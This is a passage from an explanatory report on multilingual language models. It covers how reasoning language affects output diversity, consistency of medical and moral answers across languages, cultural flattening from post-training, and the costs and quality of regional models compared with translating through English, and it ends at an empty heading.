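Reasoning in another language raised the score by 5.3 to 7.7 points on average, or about one more distinct answer in 15. Quality, as rated by another model, fell by only 1.0 to 2.2 points out of 100, so the extra answers were not simply nonsense. The gain was smaller on a second set of questions, where it was just half a point for Qwen3-32B. Mixing languages also worked about as well as a large increase in randomness. With Qwen3-8B, mixed languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave roughly the same variety as English at 2.0. (This temperature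 controls how often a model picks less likely words, and is unrelated to the one used to set the language mixture.)

Xu and Zhang also found that the languages whose internal states were farthest from English tended to give the most variety, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. They suggest that different languages take the model into different regions of its "thinking space". The table suggests, however, that the extra variety does not come from different concepts. Norwegian produced more variety than Chinese in all four models, even though Norwegian is closely related to English and comes from a culturally similar country, while Chinese is unrelated to English and has many distinctions that English lacks. Chinese is also one of the languages these models handle best. A more likely explanation is that a model's reasoning is less settled in a language that was less common in its training data,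 so it reaches a wider range of answers.

Xu and Zhang then applied the method to multiple-choice questions about cultural knowledge and values. They scored the answers by entropy, so a model did best if it spread its choices evenly over the options, or over the countries linked to them. Mixing languages raised the score on values from 40 to 59 out of 100 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-32B, asking for novel answers in English worked better, scoring 53 compared with 50. But a model that chose at random would also score well, because entropy doesn't measure whether an answer is true of any country. Xu and Zhang describe entropy as only a proxy for cultural pluralism.

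Better conceptual coverage can also lower output diversity. If a model has learned the Hindi word *chacha* (father's younger brother), all 15 of its answers should be that a *chacha* is younger than the father, which would give it the lowest possible diversity score.

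## Deciding whose concept governs when languages disagree

Once a model has learned the distinctions that several languages make, the same question can have different right answers in different languages. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which speakers of two languages disagree only because the closest equivalent words in their languages differ in meaning. The speakers accept the same facts and neither is mistaken, but the developer still has to decide which concept the model should use.

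### Knowing how in English and Japanese

The cases come from a debate in philosophy about whether knowing how to do something means having an ability or knowing certain facts. Mizumoto, in *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Linguistic Variance*, had earlier compared the answers of ordinary English and Japanese speakers to such questions and found very large differences. In Japanese, being able to do something was neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing how to do it. A ski instructor who can teach a jump but can't land it may know how to do it. Someone who sings a song well at karaoke may not know how to sing it, possibly because the common Japanese phrase *utai-kata o shitte iru* literally means "know the way of singing".

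A developer can follow one of two norms. Consistency across languages means giving the same answer to the same question in every language, which requires a single concept for all languages. Fidelity to speakers, which Mizumoto and colleagues call consistency with folk judgments, means using each word as ordinary speakers of that language use it. When speakers of different languages disagree, a model can't follow both norms.

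Mizumoto and colleagues asked four 2024 chatbots about cases of know-how in English and Japanese. Answers differed between chatbots, and a single chatbot's answers were sometimes inconsistent. The researchers see this as a conflict between developers' policies, though the developers may never have considered the question. A few cases in two languages can't show how often such conflicts arise.

### One singer under both norms

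Suppose a choir keeps notes on its singers in English and Japanese, and a model writes both versions. One singer performs a difficult song well by ear but couldn't explain how to sing it. English speakers would normally say she knows how to sing it, since she just did, but Japanese speakers may say she doesn't.

| Policy | English note | Japanese note | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, with the English concept | Knows how | Knows how | A Japanese reader asks her to coach the others |
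| Consistency, with the Japanese concept | Doesn't know how | Doesn't know how | An English reader thinks she can't sing the song |
| Fidelity to speakers | Knows how | Doesn't know how | A bilingual reader sees a contradiction |

Using one language's concept in both languages is convenient for people who work in both, but it misleads people who read only the language whose concept the developer dropped. Because models learn mostly from English, the dropped concept will usually be the other language's. Letting each language keep its own concept works well for people who read only one of them, but it causes trouble when someone compares or translates texts.

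The model can avoid all three problems by writing in both notes that she sings the song well but can't explain how. This takes more words, and the model must first detect that the two phrases differ.

Consistency could also change how people speak. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites evidence that words favoured by ChatGPT became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. If a popular model always used the Japanese phrase in its English sense, some speakers might adopt that sense. However, the evidence is about how often people use certain words, and changing what a word means may be harder.

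### A procedure for four kinds of question

Answers can differ between languages for reasons other than word meaning, and the right policy depends on the reason. The table gives a procedure for four kinds of question. Its questions about facts that hold everywhere and about rules that vary by country correspond to the region-agnostic and region-conditional questions of Romanou and colleagues.

| Kind of question | Example | What to hold constant | What to state openly |
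|---|---|---|---|
| Fact that holds everywhere | How a drug acts on the body | The answer | How certain it is |
| Rule that varies by country | When to start cancer screening | The answer for a given country, whatever the language | Which country the answer is for |
| Concept that varies by language | Whether a singer knows how to sing a song | The description of the case | That the other language's word would apply differently, if the user works in both |
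| Moral judgment | Whether parents may demand a paternity test | The facts, the reasons and any verdict | Whether the answer reports opinions or gives advice, and how far people disagree |

One request can combine several kinds of question. Suppose a woman asks whether she may hide her father's medicine in his food. Crushing the tablet affects the drug the same way everywhere, while the law on consent depends on the country. Whether she would wrong him is a moral question, and she may put it in terms of a duty that English has no exact word for. A good answer would deal with each part separately.

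Nobody knows how well models can tell which questions should have the same answer in every language and which may have different answers. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, reviewed the research on multilingual medical models and found no benchmark that separates the two kinds of question.

### Medical facts and national guidelines

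The makers of most multilingual medical benchmarks assume that each question has the same correct answer everywhere. They translate the questions, keep the original answers and count any difference as an error. This is right for questions of fact. For example, Xu and Hu, cited by Bui and colleagues, found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated depression as less severe in Chinese than in English. The same symptoms can't be milder in Chinese, so at least one set of ratings was wrong.

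The same approach penalises good local advice. Dey and colleagues used HealthBench, a medical benchmark based on Western clinical standards, to test a chatbot that gives Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health. The benchmark marked down dietary advice for India because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and rejected breastfeeding advice that left out US federal law.

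Medical rules differ even between countries that practice similar medicine. American guidelines base the decision to treat osteoporosis on bone density and a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with more than fifty.

The language of a question is a poor guide to which country's rules apply. A question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a national crisis service when it gave emotional support in German, but not in the other five languages tested. The service is useful to people in the country it covers, but a German speaker elsewhere would need a different one. If the country matters and the user hasn't mentioned it, the model should ask or say which country it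 has assumed.

Professionals disagree about the general policy. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model's medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% chose consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Overall, 61% of specialists in language technology chose consistency.

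The survey asked about a single policy for all of medicine, so some respondents may have been thinking of drugs and others of guidelines. No study has tested which policy serves patients better. Bui and colleagues also put the question to 11 language models acting as medical professionals. In English, 84% of the answers favoured consistency, but in German only 69% did.

### When a model ignores the stated country

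Knowing the country helps only if the model uses it. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, give the example of a model that names Shakespeare to a British user who writes in English, and Cervantes to the same user in Spanish. They asked three open-weight models multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages and measured agreement between the languages:

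κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is how often two languages led to the same answer, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Resck and colleagues count every invalid answer as a separate option, so a model can't raise its score by failing in the same way in several languages.

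| Model | No nationality given | Nationality given | Nationality given, after consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country made little difference on average. Training the model helped more. For each question, the researchers took the answer it gave in the most languages and trained the model to prefer that answer in all eight languages.

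A model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language would score a perfect 1 for agreement, even though the answer is wrong for that user. Resck and colleagues checked for this separately and report that the trained models mostly still followed the stated nationality. But a majority vote would be a poor way to settle differences in concepts because, like averaging, it favours what most languages share.

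### Moral verdicts in English and Chinese

A model's moral verdicts can also change with the language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a story about wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents' demand in English and supported it in Chinese.

To find out why, the researchers separately varied the language of the story and the language in which the model wrote out its reasoning. They used 847 dilemmas from an English-language internet forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. If *Y*(*s*, *r*) is the share of harsh verdicts with the story in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*, the effect of the reasoning language is

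Δ = ½ ( | *Y*(en, zh) − *Y*(en, en) | + | *Y*(zh, zh) − *Y*(zh, en) | )

Across nine models, changing the language a model reasoned in shifted its verdicts on the dilemmas by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the story shifted them by 3.5 points. People also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, but they know which language they are using. Users seldom choose the language a model reasons in, so its verdict may depend on a technical setting unrelated to the dilemma.

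### Comparing a model with the people who speak each language

Such shifts might still be defensible if a model's judgments in each language matched the views of that language's speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They used 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which survey people in many countries. Each question asks how far an act can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered each question ten times in every language used for the surveys. For countries with several languages, the researchers weighted the model's answers by the share of questionnaires in each language.

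The model's answers varied between languages, but often not in the way people's do. They matched the surveys best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The differences between Western and other countries shrank, while those within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

The pattern depended on the subject. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and similar acts more strongly than people in most countries do, with hardly any variation. On abortion, divorce, homosexuality, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed close to Western views in every language. It was generally more accepting of political violence than people are, and its answers varied more between countries than theirs. Vicario and colleagues describe the model as more restrictive than non-Western populations on abortion and similar subjects, which contradicts their statement that it stays near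 the views of Western populations, who are more accepting.

Some of the shrinkage comes from the method. Countries that share a language get the same answers from the model, so Argentina and Chile can't differ. English accounts for 86% of Kenya's score, which pulls it towards Australia's. But many of the non-Western countries use languages that no Western country shares, so the method is unlikely to explain all of the shrinkage.

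Another test supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), models rated the acceptability of behaviour in short stories in nine languages. The ratings varied no more between languages for the 15 stories where a country's institutions should matter than for the 9 where they shouldn't. With so few stories, the test could have missed a modest difference, but it provides no evidence that the variation reflects what speakers have lived through.

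### Does fidelity lead to relativism?

One objection to fidelity is that it makes truth depend on the language. If a model judges as each language's speakers do, it will call the same act wrong in one language and acceptable in another. It could never tell the speakers of a language that most of them are mistaken, and a dissenter who asked it for help would get only the majority view.

The objection fails for differences in word meaning. According to the English note, the singer knows how to sing the song, and according to the Japanese note, she doesn't. Both can be true because the phrases mean different things, just as a temperature can be 20 in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit. Accepting both notes from a model therefore doesn't require a theory on which truth is relative.

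Moral disagreements usually aren't about word meaning. Two German speakers who disagree about divorce can both know what "justified" means. A survey showing that most people oppose divorce measures their beliefs, so being faithful to the meaning of words doesn't require a model to change its verdict from one language to the next. The results of Vicario and colleagues add a practical reason to keep the verdict constant. The model's verdicts often don't track its users' views, so letting the language decide would make its advice inconsistent without making it faithful to the speakers.

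A model can still describe what people believe, as long as it doesn't present the description as advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how this distinction became unclear with Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated Americans. Critics objected when its developers presented it as a future source of moral judgment. Descriptions can also mislead by leaving out disagreement. The same survey cites Takemoto's finding that language models express nearly absolute preferences on dilemmas where people's answers are more evenly spread.

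Words are harder to separate from beliefs when the moral concept varies between languages. Li and colleagues labelled each dilemma by the moral concerns it raised, including respect for authority. Dividing authority into duty within the family (Chinese *xiào*) and loyalty to institutions (*zhōng*) improved their predictions of verdicts. A user who asks in Chinese whether an act violates *xiào* needs an answer that uses *xiào* correctly, and "obedience" would be a poor substitute. The model can explain what the duty involves and then discuss whether that duty should decide the matter.

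This leaves open whose norms a consistent verdict should follow. A model that gives the same moral advice in every language could be giving Western advice in all of them. Mizumoto and colleagues say that choosing between the norms is a moral and political problem as well as a technical one, and that nobody has a definitive answer yet. If a model states the reasons for its verdict, a user can at least see and reject them.

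### Does fidelity turn speakers into a type?

Another objection is that fidelity treats a language as one culture and its speakers as interchangeable. Models do tend to produce stereotypes when a prompt names a culture. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked a Gemini model for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom, and told it to avoid clichés. Each prompt named either one of five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil) or no culture. The model produced 20 metaphors in English for each combination of topic and cultural setting.

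Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 used the same image, a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky. Most of those for China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Chang and colleagues measured variety by the average distance between the metaphors' embeddings. For death, the distance was 0.066 for India, 0.076 for China and 0.191 when the prompt named no country. American metaphors for freedom also varied little. Their distance was 0.114, the lowest of any country for that concept, compared with 0.228 when no country was named.

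The researchers also tested whether the metaphors the model produced when no country was named were closer to the American ones than to those of each other country. They were significantly closer in 6 of 20 comparisons, all about time, death or freedom, and significantly farther in 2. The other 12 showed no significant difference. The model therefore has a Western default for some concepts, but not for family or success.

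The audit covers a single model and doesn't compare it with people. Many people in India or China might also choose a well-known image if asked for a metaphor rooted in their culture. The repetition is still a problem for a teacher or writer who wants more than one idea. Using several models may help only a little. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), three models adapted maths problems to the cultures of seven languages. They fully agreed on how to adapt a detail in only 33.5% of cases, but each chose from a narrow pool of items.

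A defender of fidelity can reply that it applies only to the meaning of words. The metaphor prompts named a culture and kept the language fixed, so their results are a reason not to guess a user's culture from the language. A model can correctly use *chacha*, the Hindi word for a father's younger brother, without guessing the user's culture or how she pictures death.

The objection partly holds even for single words, because speakers of one language don't all share the same concepts. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people for common nouns such as "penguin". Each person assumed that others shared their meaning. A model can safely follow usage where nearly all speakers agree, as with *chacha*. Where speakers are divided, it should describe the case in more words or say that usage varies.

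### What post-training does to differences between people

Post-training may make a model's answers more uniform. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) studies conceptual diversity, or how much individuals' concepts differ within a population. It compares five pairs of open-weight models. One model in each pair had been aligned, here meaning trained further on people's or other models' preferences between answers.

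In one experiment, each model played 150 people who twice named the colour they associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation". The measure of diversity for a word is

*d* = average of | Δ<sub>internal</sub> − Δ<sub>population</sub> | / √2

Δ<sub>internal</sub> is the difference between one person's two colours, and Δ<sub>population</sub> is the average difference between people. If everyone shares the same vague association, the two are about equal and *d* is near zero. If each person has a firm association of their own, *d* is large. People had an average *d* of 15.82, and all the models scored lower.

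Alignment lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, which is small compared with the human figure, so most of the shortfall must have other causes. In a second experiment, on which animals or politicians are most alike, alignment lowered the estimated probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of a word by 0.079. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. All the models had 7 billion parameters and worked only in English, so the effect on large multilingual models is unknown. Xu and Zhang also ask, but did not test, whether training that moves other languages' internal states towards English makes answers in those languages less varied.

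Training a model on survey answers from many countries can flatten the differences between them much further. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as particular people, such as a female teacher from China. Training improved the models' match with real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the average difference between simulated people from different countries fell from a range of 17.5 to 31.2 points to 10.6 or less, compared with 37.9 among real respondents.

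This may be partly because a model rewarded for matching individual answers does best by always choosing the majority view. If 60% of a group would say yes, a model that always says yes matches a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that says yes 60% of the time represents the group better but matches a randomly chosen member only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Developers can train models to represent several views instead of one average. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) describes two such methods. MaxMin-RLHF learns separate scoring models for groups with different preferences, and Modular Pluralism combines a general model with smaller ones trained for particular communities. Whether these methods avoid stereotypes depends on how developers define the groups. For example, treating all Arabic speakers as one group would hide disagreements among them, as a single average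 does.

Post-training also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found in *How I Aligned Your Model* that this training carries over unevenly from English to other languages. They produced training examples in 44 languages, some with local content, and included harmless requests so that models would not learn to refuse too often.

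## Deciding how much to spend, and whether to translate through English instead

Testing for concepts, collecting text and training a larger model all cost money, and giving other languages a bigger share of the training can slightly lower performance in English. A developer could avoid much of this with a cascade, which translates a user's question into English, has a strong model answer it, and translates the answer back. A developer could also build a separate model for one language or region. The choice depends partly on price and partly on why people want models to cover more concepts.

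### What the three options cost

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist, points out in Stanford University's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind* that a company can keep one big model up to date more easily than hundreds of separate ones. But people who use that model in other languages may pay more than English speakers. Escobar (2026), in *Usar IA en ciertos idiomas cuesta hasta 17 veces más*, reports on an analysis of 200 languages in which the same text cost up to 17 times as much in some languages as in English.

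A cascade doesn't avoid this charge, because a model still has to read the question and write the answer in the user's language. Suppose the question and answer together take *n* tokens in English and *m* times as many in the user's language. Direct use takes *mn* tokens, while a cascade takes

*mn* + 2*n*

because a model also writes and then reads English versions of both. For a language that needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English, a cascade uses 2.3 times as many tokens as direct use. This leaves out any reasoning before the answer, and a cheap dedicated translator would narrow the difference.

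Teams that build regional models now usually start from a model that someone else has released. SEA-LION, a project for Southeast Asian languages, first trained two models from scratch, with only 3 and 7 billion parameters (Hult, *The world's best AI models operate in English*, 2025). For its fourth version, the team trained a Gemma model on about 500 billion more tokens and a Qwen model on about 100 billion (*OpenSeal*, 2026). The developers of Latam-GPT, a Chilean-led model intended to reduce cultural bias (Linna, *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, 2026), trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 300 billion more tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English (*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, 2026).

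A common rule of thumb gives the computation for such a run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Latam-GPT's final training run comes to about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 88,000 hours, which would cost $220,000 at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. Training the larger Apertus model from scratch took about 50 times as much computation. But the final run is only part of the cost. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Latam-GPT has been in development for two years and involves about 60 institutions in 15 countries. Microsoft is contributing $250,000 in cloud credits, which last until February 2027.

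An adapted model also becomes outdated when its base model does. Latam-GPT is built on Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, so its team will have to repeat the training on a newer model or fall behind.

### Whether regional models are better

Building a model for a particular country or language doesn't guarantee better results. Mid-sized general models such as GPT-4.1-mini do at least as well as PatagonIA, a model for Chilean Spanish, on the cultural questions in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*. In the kinship test by Pardasani and Singh, India's Sarvam-M did much worse than the general model GLM-5.1, though the comparison is a little unfair because one of the three languages tested was Korean.

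There is better evidence that SEA-LION treats its languages evenly. *SEA-NLI* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if one statement about Southeast Asian culture follows from another. A 32-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION v4 scored 86.1 out of 100 in the region's languages and 87.9 in English. Models shared by many languages often perform less evenly. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), all six model families were less accurate in languages with less available text. The largest models scored only 60 to 69% in the languages with the least text, where guessing gives 50%. Even TinyAya, whose developers promised more equal support, did much better in well-resourced languages.

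Two projects are too recent to be included in these comparisons. India presented its Chariot-1 text and voice models on 26 November 2026, as Rodríguez Delis (2026) reports in *India presenta modelos soberanos de IA para textos y voz*. Companies in Mexico are training a model on the country's indigenous languages, according to El Economista's *Entrenan en México modelo de lenguaje con IA* (2026).

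| | Shared model, used directly | Regional or single-language model | Translation through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for the developer, but spread over all users | A few hundred thousand dollars or more for a large adapted model, plus staff and data | Little to build, more tokens per answer |
| Quality | Best models are strong, but weaker where text is scarce | Varies, and often no better than a good general model | Limited by the worse of the two translations |
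| Upkeep | One system | New training whenever the base model falls behind | Two translation steps to check for every language |
| Concepts that English lacks | Available if the training text uses them often enough | More local text to learn them from, but habits inherited from the base model | Kept only if the translator spells them out |

### The case for translating

One argument for translating through English is that English can use a phrase where it has no single word. A translator can write "cooked rice" for Swahili *wali* and "father's younger brother" for Hindi *chacha*, and a strong model can reason about either phrase. With translation, every improvement in the model's English also benefits every other language at once. On this view, a developer should pay for one excellent translator and leave the concepts of 7,000 languages out of the main model.

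Early experiments supported this. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) had seven models translate test questions into English and then answer their own translations. Average accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.5 points for every model, even though the models received no new information. The gain was largest for the biggest model, so the researchers expected it to grow with scale. But people had translated all the test sets from English, so the questions contained little that is hard to express in English.

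The best recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (March 2026), Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 English patient documents into eight languages and back. A program then measured how close the results were in meaning to the originals, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.952 for the four well-resourced languages and 0.948 for Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which was not a statistically significant difference. Using a different model for the return translation changed the overall average by only 0.001, so the models were not just undoing their own mistakes. Two years earlier, another study had found significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese.

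Anyaegbuna and colleagues caution that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that translation quality is equal across languages. On a second measure, which compares translations with professional ones, the low-resource languages did clearly worse (0.837 against 0.879). All the scores were automatic, and a similarity score can stay high when a translation gets one dose wrong. The documents, on cancer and vaccines, were also written in English for American patients. The results therefore show that models can express English concepts in Tagalog, but a cascade also has to translate from Tagalog into English.

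### Direct and translated answers compared

The table collects results from newer tests. The figures are percentages, and only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Task | Language | Model | Direct | Through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Spanish | DeepSeek-v3.1 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Exam questions | Swahili | DeepSeek-v3.1 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Exam questions | Yoruba | DeepSeek-v3.1 | 39.0 | 61.6 |
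| Checking claims | Greek | A Llama model | 24.7 | 64.2 |
| Checking claims | Romanian | A Llama model | 17.9 | 50.5 |
| General and cultural questions | Kazakh | Five English-first models | 88.2 | 87.1 |
| Tasks set in a local culture | 14 languages | One model setup | 44.5 | 36.4 |

The exam results come from *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which translation raised average accuracy across ten languages from 72.5% to 81.7%. About half of that gain is due to Korean, where direct accuracy was a suspiciously low 36.1%. The same model scored 84.8% after translating the same questions from Korean, so it can evidently process the language, and the low score is probably due to a fault in the prompt or the scoring. Without Korean, the average gain is about 5 points, nearly all of it in the languages with less text.

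In the claim-checking test from *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), translation helped the Llama model a great deal, but it still fell well short of the 80% it reached on English claims. The five models that Beibitkhan tested in Kazakh gained nothing from translation, and their answers shrank from an average of 130 words to 80. On the cultural tasks in *CulturALL* (2026), models scored 8 points lower when the prompts were in English. In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found that translation helped on standard tasks, while the original language was often better for questions about culture.

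Translating into English helps a model that is weak in a language answer questions that mean the same everywhere, but the gain disappears as the model improves. Etxaniz and colleagues expected the opposite. Perhaps the gain disappears because strong models already do some of the translation themselves. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that models nearly always write their reasoning in English, whatever language they answer in. For local questions, the best commercial models already do better in the original language.

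### Where translation is weakest

Languages with little text most need help from English, but they are also the languages models translate worst. *M-GATE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between the logarithm of a language's share of web text and how well models preserve meaning when translating into it. German scored 0.88 for preservation of meaning, Guarani 0.31 and Quechua 0.30. The medical study classes Tagalog and Haitian Creole as low-resource, but the label evidently covers languages in very different positions.

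Skorobogat and colleagues passed 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back to English. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, preserved the meaning well enough in 97% of cases when all the languages were well-resourced. The rate was 78.5% through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and 40% through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The next-best model averaged 32% on these last two chains. A cascade should do better, because it has two translations instead of five. If each step in the Swahili chain is equally likely to succeed, its chance is 0.785<sup>1/5</sup>, or 95%, and a cascade would succeed about 91% of the time. On the other hand, a text could pass with four major errors.

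Translating an answer from English back into the user's language is usually harder than translating the question into English. In tests on Bhili, a language of western India, *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) reports better translations out of the language than into it. A Bhili speaker may therefore get a bad translation of a sound English answer.

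Cascades also lose information that the last step needs. Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, describe a Malay question about what people eat first when they break the Ramadan fast. The English answer was "dates", and the final step translated it as *tarikh*, a calendar date, because it no longer had the question. When the researchers also gave that step the original question, its English translation and the reasoning, it produced *kurma*, the fruit. This change improved results significantly in 18 of 30 combinations of model and test, made no clear difference in 10 and worsened them in 2. The original question provided most of the benefit. However, *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) reports that giving a model the same content in two languages can confuse it.

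Mazumder and colleagues also found that cascades did better than direct answers in most of their tests. All three of their models were small or old, and another model rated only 27 to 65% of the models' translations into English as faithful.

Keeping the original question can help the model recover *wali* at the last step, but only if the model knows that *wali* is cooked rice. Translating it as "cooked rice" in the English version requires the same knowledge. Aliya Bhatia, a policy analyst whom Hult interviewed, says that models make up a translation for a word that another culture lacks. Translating through English therefore moves the need for conceptual coverage from the model that answers to the one that translates, and someone still has to collect the Swahili text.

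### Why cover more concepts at all

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Of the 188 that measured diversity, a large majority endorsed it without saying why. The survey sorts the reasons it found into ethical ones, such as serving all users equally, and practical ones, such as better performance. It also cites the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar's warning against endorsing diversity in every case, since a request for a story may call for many different answers but a factual question calls for one right answer.

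Equal service is the easiest reason to defend. If people increasingly use models for medical advice, schoolwork and jobs, those whose language the models handle badly miss out on benefits that others get. But this is an argument for good answers at a fair price, however the system produces them. If translating through English gave Swahili speakers answers as good as those English speakers get, equal service would be no reason to prefer another method.

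Epistemic justice is more closely tied to concepts. Philosophers speak of epistemic injustice when someone is wronged as a knower, for example because others lack the concepts to understand what that person says. Paula Helm and colleagues applied the idea to language technology in 2024, arguing that systems built around dominant languages can be precise about those speakers' cultures while limiting what other communities can express. A model that translates every Hindi word for a kind of uncle as "uncle" has this fault even if its exam scores are perfect. The fault is a nuisance in a birthday greeting but could be serious when a court or clinic uses a model to record a person's account.

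There is weaker support for the hope that covering more languages will make writing and thinking less uniform. Models influence how people speak, and post-training can narrow a model's range of concepts. But a model can learn many languages and still give similar answers in all of them, particularly if it always reasons in English. A developer worried about uniform writing should measure how varied the model's outputs are and work directly on making them more varied.

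Some people value linguistic diversity for its own sake. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that the kinship vocabularies of different languages each come close to the best possible compromise between simplicity and informativeness, so English is not a standard that the others fail to meet. But a language survives because people speak it to their children, so if survival is the aim, recordings and teaching materials may help more than a chatbot.

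### Whether "diversity" is too vague to guide design

Estève and colleagues found about 80 measures of diversity under more than 100 names. Ecologists had the same trouble, and in 1971 one of them called species diversity a "nonconcept". They have since largely agreed on a family of measures called Hill numbers, which convert an uneven mixture into the number of equally common types that would be just as diverse. One of them is

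*D* = e<sup>*H*</sup>

where *H* is the entropy of the shares. Applied to the three-language example used earlier for temperature sampling, *D* is 1.4 when the languages have 90, 9 and 1% of the text, 2.6 when they have 57, 28 and 15%, and 3 when they have equal shares.

So a developer can define diversity precisely, but the measure may still not be relevant. Equal shares of Swedish, Danish and Norwegian also give a *D* of 3, although these languages have far more in common than Swahili, Hindi and Korean do. *D* also doesn't measure whether the model learned any concepts from the text. The complaint about vagueness is fair when a developer promises "a more diverse model", but not when the team sets a target it can test, such as "choose correctly between *mchele* and *wali* in 95% of new sentences".

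### Publicity and better uses of the money

Some projects may be motivated more by prestige than by need. News coverage presented Chariot-1 as a demonstration of India's ability to build its own AI. TeleSemana points out that Microsoft's agreement with the Latam-GPT team doesn't specify the terms on which others may use a model its backers call open. Koyejo thinks factors other than performance currently shape such decisions.

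A government may have good reasons to want its own model, such as keeping a service running if a foreign supplier withdraws. A model built on downloaded parameters gives it that protection, even if the parameters came from abroad. One can tell a useful project from one made for publicity by asking for scores in each language, on tests that speakers helped to write, and for a budget that continues after the launch. SEA-LION's developers provide such scores, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a public set of tests in which native speakers take part at every stage.

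The money might also do more good elsewhere. The cost of a concept test or a text collection depends only partly on how many people speak the language, so the cost per speaker is much higher for small languages. A million dollars is about 1 cent per speaker for Swahili (80 million speakers), 5 cents for Kazakh (19 million), 67 cents for Nahuatl (1.5 million) and $5 for Breton (200,000, nearly all of whom also speak French). A foundation that could spend the million on vaccines needs an estimate of how much speakers would benefit, which exam scores don't measure. The comparison matters less for an AI company, which would usually spend the money on another product feature instead.

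Waiting is another option. The best Yoruba score on Anthropic's page rose sharply between two versions, without any outside funding. Outside funders who pay for general coverage of a widely spoken language may therefore be paying for progress that would soon have happened anyway. Nobody has shown similar progress on concepts that English lacks, so outside funding is more likely to make a difference there.

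### A decision for Swahili

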